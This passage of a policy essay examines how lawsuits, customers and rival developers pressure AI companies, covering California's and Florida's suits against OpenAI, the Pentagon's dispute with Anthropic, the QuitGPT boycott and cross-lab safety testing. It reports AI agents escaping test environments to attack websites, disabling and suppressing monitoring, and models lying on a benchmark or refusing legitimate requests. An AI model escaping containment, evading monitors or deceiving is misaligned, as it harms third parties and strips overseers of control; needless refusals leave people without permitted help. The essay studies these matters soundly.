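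The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of losing control. Some of the cases may have been brief and harmless, and others as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also gives only one side's account, and no court has tested its claims.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the state's two legal claims. The first uses the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms a right the whole community shares. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a broad nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public in a comparable way, which may be harder because most of the alleged harm is a risk of future attacks.

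The complaint's title page cites those two laws but not SB 53, and major press accounts do not mention an SB 53 claim either. The state could still argue within its first claim that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. This is close to the Midas Project's argument, but it concerns a different promise and comes from a party that can sue.

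Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. It covers ordinary deception and lets a judge order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and provides only for a fine.

California wants the judge to do that. It also wants OpenAI to remove the alleged nuisance, give up profits from the conduct and pay civil penalties. Headwaters Wire puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, they could owe billions. The injunction may matter more to safety than the size of the penalties.

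Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Bonta's office, the *Los Angeles Times* reports, OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. But the state also says it learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI, and that number was not public. So OpenAI seems to have given investigators some useful information, even if it withheld most of what they wanted.

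OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. He did not deny, in the published parts of his statement, that the incidents happened.

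He has a point about the rest of the industry, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into systems during testing. An order against OpenAI alone might leave its competitors free to train models the same way. But an attorney general has to sue one developer first, and a ruling against it would show the others what a California court will accept. Bonta may also sue another developer later, since he said he was examining Anthropic.

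California sued even though it had a financial reason to go easy on the AI industry. The *Los Angeles Times* cites a finding that the state's AI industry drew $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

### Florida's attempt to halt model development

Florida sued OpenAI the month before the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI and Altman personally marketed ChatGPT as safe when it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data. He sued after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the 2025 shootings at Florida State University. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation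 and public nuisance. The state wants damages, a permanent injunction, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Florida sued only under state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which probably helped it keep the case in state court. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back because the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

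On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. According to WLRN, it would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, claiming the chatbot has human attributes it lacks, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

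Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that he quoted Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also quoted Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who had written that he thought broader interventions were needed. Uthmeier presented his motion as an answer to the "cry for help" from OpenAI's leaders, who had said governments should act. In a video the same day, he invited Altman to join the request if he meant what he said.

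The request to halt development faces several legal problems. Florida relies on a consumer law that allows an injunction "effective throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could bind it outside Florida. A judge could more easily control what OpenAI offers people in Florida, such as access to ChatGPT for minors.

The halt also goes well beyond the original lawsuit. The June complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, and Florida did not ask in it for a stop to model development. OpenAI could argue that Florida is using a consumer case to seek control over research that has not reached any consumer. Florida could reply that OpenAI's statements about safety are central to the case, and that a company that cannot contain its models in testing has no basis for calling its products safe. I think OpenAI has the stronger argument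 on the halt and Florida has the stronger one on the marketing claims.

A judge willing to order approval by an independent third party would still have to decide who that party should be and what it should check. No public body in Florida approves AI training runs, and even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. An order that required "approval" without setting a standard could block every training run or none, depending on whom OpenAI asked.

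Uthmeier argues that the state's consumer law requires him to prove less than usual to get the order. He says he needs to show only a clear legal right to it, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win at trial. No court appears to have granted the motion so far.

OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion. It announced the pause on 25 September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in its test environment. Pusateri said the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and asked for industry-wide rules. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of California's complaint, the pause ended on 1 October, three days after Florida's motion. OpenAI decided when to pause and when to resume, and an injunction would have taken away its power to decide when to resume.

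At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults when California filed, according to the Associated Press. Most of those cases concern the advice and companionship the chatbot offers, rather than how OpenAI tests its models.

### The FTC's industry-wide probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating the whole AI industry. An official confirmed this on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

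The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, and it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. More often it reaches a settlement that sets rules for the company's conduct for many years, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks them. A federal investigation of several developers would avoid OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, and it would not be limited to one state. But an investigation alone does not change any developer's legal duties, and the FTC has not announced a case against any of them over it.

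### Does quoting a developer's own disclosures discourage disclosure?

Both states built their cases partly on OpenAI's own statements about itself. NPR reports that California drew on the company's disclosures, and the Associated Press gives two examples that Bonta used against it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

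OpenAI released detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack and let outside investigators in, and California sued it anyway. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. If they write shorter reports and turn investigators away, outsiders would lose much of the information they now get, because they usually cannot see an agent escape from a test unless it attacks someone who notices. Wijk and colleagues had the same worry about their own investigation.

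Silence is risky for a developer too. If OpenAI had hidden its role in the Hugging Face attack and investigators had traced the agents back to it, the company would have faced a much worse case. Its disclosures also help its defence. Pusateri cited them as proof that the company takes the problem seriously, and a judge setting a penalty may give it credit for them.

California objects to what OpenAI withheld at least as much as to what it published. The state's main complaints are that OpenAI reassured the public while its monitoring was failing, and that it then refused to give investigators a full account. A developer hoping to avoid a similar lawsuit could start by making fewer promises about its controls and answering subpoenas more fully. SB 53 now requires incident reports and penalises false ones, but it defines incidents narrowly, so a company could still leave many escapes unreported.

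A prosecutor can reasonably use a company's incident report to prove that the incident happened, since otherwise a company could escape responsibility for anything by announcing it first. Using a company's research paper on the difficulty of supervising models against it seems more harmful, because regulators need that research and the company did not have to publish it.

Florida's use of general warnings is the most likely to backfire. Christiano and Pachocki described a danger and called for action, but neither admitted breaking a law. If executives expect to see such statements in court filings, they may stop making them in public. Uthmeier can respond that when a company believes its work could be catastrophic and continues anyway, that belief is relevant to whether it acted recklessly.

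Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a precaution that a company took after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rule is meant to let companies fix dangers without fearing that the repair will be treated as an admission of fault. It usually doesn't protect a report that explains what went wrong. A legislature could extend some protection to prompt and complete incident reports, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself and for anything it hid.

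OpenAI has kept publishing so far. Its October report on disabled monitoring and its November research both came out after Florida had quoted its leaders in court and California had served its subpoena. These releases are weak evidence that legal pressure doesn't discourage publication, because OpenAI may have planned them earlier and was under unusual scrutiny. What OpenAI and its rivals publish after California's lawsuit will be better evidence.

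## When does pressure from customers work, and which way does it push?

A customer can press a developer without proving that anyone broke a law. It can write conditions into a purchase contract, refuse to buy, or join a consumer boycott, in which many small customers leave together and publicly say why. Companies and governments mostly use the first two because they are big enough to negotiate. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT can only accept the standard terms or leave.

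Everyday use probably leads customers to ask for fewer safeguards, because users notice when a model refuses a request but seldom notice the harm a safeguard prevented. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

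### What large buyers ask for

A buyer worried about safety can ask for an audit right, which lets the buyer or an expert it appoints inspect the developer's tests and records, and for incident notice, which requires the developer to tell the buyer promptly when something goes wrong. Contracts also limit use, though the developer usually imposes these limits on the buyer. Insurers can ask for similar terms before they offer cover.

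The best-documented large buyer is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It demanded a lot of Anthropic on security, vetting the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

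The Pentagon wanted more proof that the models were secure, but it also wanted fewer restrictions on what it could do with them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Under that provision, the developer could no longer forbid a use that the law allowed.

Congress may eventually require notice of incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

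### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without human oversight. The Pentagon granted Anthropic its clearances while both bans were in force.

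In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei, its chief executive, explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

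Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

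Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and also said that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

An ordinary customer can only withdraw its own spending, here a contract worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic's revenue from other customers. Anthropic told the court that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the value of the contract. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

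Almost 500 employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google signed in support of it, according to Townhall (2026). Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief for Anthropic in one of its lawsuits (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). So did 149 former judges, retired senior officers and several technology trade associations. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label. This support helped Anthropic argue its case in court, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to withdraw the label.

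### The argument for the Pentagon

The Pentagon claims that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. A company that sells aircraft does not choose which lawful missions they fly. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

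The practical worry is that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, when a refusal could get people killed. The Pentagon cited the CDC's trouble with refused prompts as evidence. It also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed letting commanders call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. If that account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

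The Pentagon also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government did not dispute this in court.

These arguments justify buying from someone else, but they are a weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for, say, its payroll. The government's conduct also suggested that it did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency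 (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
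| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Label struck down, with a permanent injunction | Label upheld for defence contracts |

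Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order defence contractors to stop all business with the company. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

The Pentagon's technical argument changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, or even see the military's prompts. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

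The D.C. Circuit's reasoning did not depend on the developer having remote access to the model. A developer can train a refusal into a model before delivery and need no further contact with it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

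The Pentagon's best technical argument is that Anthropic could have trained a later model to refuse the uses that the two bans prohibited. The bans themselves were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon's tests before deployment would probably catch an obvious refusal, but no test covers every situation a soldier might face.

The reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could try the same label on another company whose safeguards it disliked. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, quoted by The Vanguard USA, saying the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

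Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Civilian agencies can use Claude. The Pentagon can exclude it from defence work, but contractors have to remove it only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse predicted that it would grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

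Anthropic has not given up either ban. Quiet negotiation loosened its terms more than Hegseth's threat did, since the company had dropped most of its restrictions before he made it. The Pentagon got the wording it wanted from another supplier on the day its deadline for Anthropic expired.

### The contract OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI agreed on 27 February to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It already had a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). It published parts of the new terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026).

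OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract ties these limits to existing rules. For example, it bars the Pentagon from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human ...", so the clause doesn't apply where no rule requires that control.

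OpenAI answers that the contract fixes the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023) and names several laws that limit surveillance. But it also uses general terms such as "applicable law" and "Department policy", which a lawyer could read as including later changes.

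OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud. OpenAI says this prevents them from powering fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device itself. The company also runs and can update its own safety filters, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. This gives OpenAI more day-to-day control than Anthropic had over the models it supplied to the Pentagon. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

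The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk partly because the company might interfere with Claude. Soon afterward, it accepted OpenAI as a supplier, even though OpenAI had live control over its model's filters. Perhaps the department trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps it cared most about the principle that a supplier may not forbid a lawful use. The second explanation better fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

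The published extracts do not require notice of incidents or give the Pentagon a right to audit. Instead, OpenAI says its cloud setup lets it check that the Pentagon is respecting the limits. That is a useful safeguard, but it depends on OpenAI being willing to confront a very large customer.

### QuitGPT and the app data

The Pentagon deal gave a sudden boost to QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel ChatGPT. The campaign had started earlier over other complaints. Futurism reports that it objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump, and to the use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

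The organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants by 2 March, as Farrant (2026) reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and 2.5 million within about a week of the deal. They later claimed four million, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop using the app, and people who had only shared news of the boycott, so it is not a count of lost customers. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* adds that the organisers also drew on app usage data. One person could easily be counted more than once. Even without double counting, 2.5 million was less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

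Independent data shows a sharp reaction and a small loss. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, reports these changes in the United States:

- People removed ChatGPT from their phones nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.
- One-star reviews rose 775% that day.
- Daily users fell 13% that day and another 5% the next, but were then down only 2% on the previous week.
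- Claude's downloads rose 37% on 27 February and 51% on 28 February. On 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

The weekly comparison is the most useful for judging the loss, because 28 February was a Saturday and some of that day's fall may reflect people using ChatGPT less at weekends. Few people remove an app on a normal day, so uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on the total number of users. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users grew 3% on Monday 2 March. Its mobile audience was still about 60 times Claude's.

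### What the boycott could have cost

If all 2.5 million people in the organisers' count had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million. That is about 3% of its annual revenue when the boycott took off, which was roughly $20 billion.

The real loss was almost certainly much smaller. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so when they leave, OpenAI loses no subscription income and saves the cost of answering their questions. Some of the people counted had only shared a post, and others had probably cancelled already or came back after a month or two. The sum leaves out customers on more expensive plans, but there would have to be a great many of them to make up the difference.

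The boycott could still have hurt OpenAI more through its reputation. A company that loses public trust may find it harder to hire researchers, win business customers or persuade politicians. People who left could also move straight to Claude, so a competitor gained from the dispute while OpenAI was trying to explain its contract. A count of cancelled subscriptions leaves out these effects, and their cost is hard to estimate.

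### Why OpenAI changed its contract

On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new wording. The original contract restricted the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this left open the use of data the government could buy from brokers, such as people's locations, web browsing and personal finances. The amendment bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

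Altman had asked Michael to rework the contract. He told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". When Axios reported the new wording, neither side had formally signed it.

Lost sales were probably not the reason, because three days is too short for cancellations to reduce revenue much, especially since people who cancel a monthly plan usually keep it until the paid month ends. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees also publicly questioned the deal while users were leaving. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance. The public anger probably made OpenAI act faster, but the evidence isn't enough to separate the boycott's effect from that of employees and outside critics.

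The change also required little of the Pentagon. One of its officials told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department had no plan to monitor Americans in this way, it gave up nothing by promising not to. It made no similar concession on autonomous weapons.

It is unclear how much the amendment protects anyone. It covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover information collected by accident. The work is done on classified networks, so boycotters cannot check it. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical and said that OpenAI's muddled messaging had only raised more questions.

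### Did the campaign get what it wanted?

Under the heading "Stop Buying Elections", a copy of the QuitGPT site makes the end of the boycott depend on a commitment from OpenAI's executives about political spending, rather than on a surveillance clause. The site also lists complaints about ChatGPT's advertising plans, its data centres and its effect on users' mental health. OpenAI could fix one of these problems and still face the boycott, which gave it less reason to fix any of them.

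An opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, citing the campaigns against Nestlé from 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. But two famous successes don't show how often easy boycotts fail. Cancelling ChatGPT is easy, and there are good alternatives, but the QuitGPT boycott was narrow only in that it targeted one company.

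A safety boycott would be more likely to succeed if it made one demand that outsiders can check, such as publishing a missing system card before a given date. Supporters would know when the developer had met it, and the developer would know that meeting it would bring its customers back.

Large buyers could copy part of the Pentagon's method for the opposite purpose. Hegseth put one standard term into every AI contract, so a developer could not avoid it by selling to a different part of the department. A group of hospitals, banks or state governments could likewise require audit rights and incident notice in all their AI contracts. They would need enough combined spending to influence developers and at least two acceptable suppliers. They would also need to be willing to use the second-best model for a while if the best supplier refused.

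## What can rival developers do to one another?

A customer can threaten to leave a developer only if a competitor will accept its business. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic partly because OpenAI agreed to a contract the same day. Rival developers can also push one another to be more careful, and unlike most outsiders, they have staff who can test a model and understand a warning about it. But they can't fine each other or demand documents, and they benefit from each other's trouble.

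### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company reached the other's models through the programming interface (API) that paying developers use. Each relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT‑4o, GPT‑4.1, o3 and o4‑mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

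*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent built on Claude invented difficult situations and played the user in long conversations, and Claude then scored the answers. GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event or making a bomb, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

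OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better at this than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4‑mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

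Each company published something flattering about its competitor, so the exercise is hard to dismiss as marketing. The comparisons are rough, though. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT‑4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tool commands in about 6% of conversations. Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking.

Access was also limited. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. It left out o3‑pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with it, and GPT‑5 was not yet available. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, so a similar exercise in 2026 would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

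Both companies reported that their next models did better on some of these problems. OpenAI also said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, so the exercise may have confirmed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed them.

A developer can also withdraw a rival's access to its models. On 1 August 2025, weeks before the joint results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service while preparing GPT‑5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

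OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models again in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. The proposed agreement would be legally binding and give each company API access to the other's commercial models, and neither could keep the other's data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*; Mint, *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*). No signed agreement appears to have followed. Like the earlier tests, the new ones would have covered only models already on sale.

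Bowman and colleagues expected such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising. They thought developers could reach more models by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

### Criticising a rival in public

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Within days Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". TechCrunch collected their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025).

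Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least did some testing and wrote it up. The concession was necessary because OpenAI had released GPT‑4.1 that spring without a system card and Google had been late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The card reported that Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. xAI's new safety framework, also dated 20 August, set the acceptable limit at 50%.

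The criticism may have helped, but xAI had another reason to publish. On 31 July it had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and the EU's duties for developers began to apply on 2 August. xAI also issued model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, which fits a continuing legal duty better than a reaction to one week of criticism. The researchers may have helped get xAI to publish a document, but they had no say over how strict its limits were.

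### Sharing threat information

Developers share some warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one developer discovers a jailbreak that works on most models, for example, it can warn the others before attackers find it.

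This is probably the easiest kind of cooperation, because a developer gives up little by sharing a warning and may need one later. The forum does not publish the warnings, so outsiders cannot count them or see whether a member acted on one. A member can also keep quiet about an incident that would embarrass it.

### Why a safety promise may depend on rivals

Anthropic's original 2023 safety framework committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

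If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones build the most powerful models, and the careful company loses the money and influence it needs to change anything. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the condition for a pause will seldom hold. A conditional promise to pause also gives rivals little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down, which makes them less likely to slow down themselves.

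A simple example shows how much depends on that expectation. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are made up and represent how good each outcome is for the company choosing, counting both its profits and the danger it faces.

| | The other slows | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down, which is worth 4 to each. A company that slows alone gets 0, while a company that races gets 3 if the other slows and 2 if the other races too. Each company therefore has to estimate the probability, *p*, that the other will slow. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better only if *p* is above 2/3. If both companies put *p* at 1/2, slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both will race even though each would prefer that both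 slow down.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than slowing is worth. Even a company that is certain the other will slow gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing.

A credible promise can solve the first version because it raises *p*. The second requires changing the payoffs, and a penalty of 2 for racing would be enough. A company that raced alone would then get 3, and two that raced would each get nothing, so slowing would be at least as good whatever the other did. SB 53's fines are far too small to change the payoffs that much.

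More competitors make agreement harder. If a company has two rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing, the chance that both slow is 64%, just under the two-thirds the company needs. Developers also train one model after another, rather than choosing once as in the example, so a company can go back to racing if a rival cheats. But it has to notice the cheating first, and a rival can train a model in secret for months.

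### Amodei's essay and the pledges that followed

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and later pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right" but made no commitment in the post.

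Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one developer's promise leading a rival to make the same one. It also required the least sacrifice of the three steps, because a company can give an evaluator access and still train at full speed. Neither company risked much if the other backed out. But evaluators could make a later slowdown easier if they let each company check what the other was doing.

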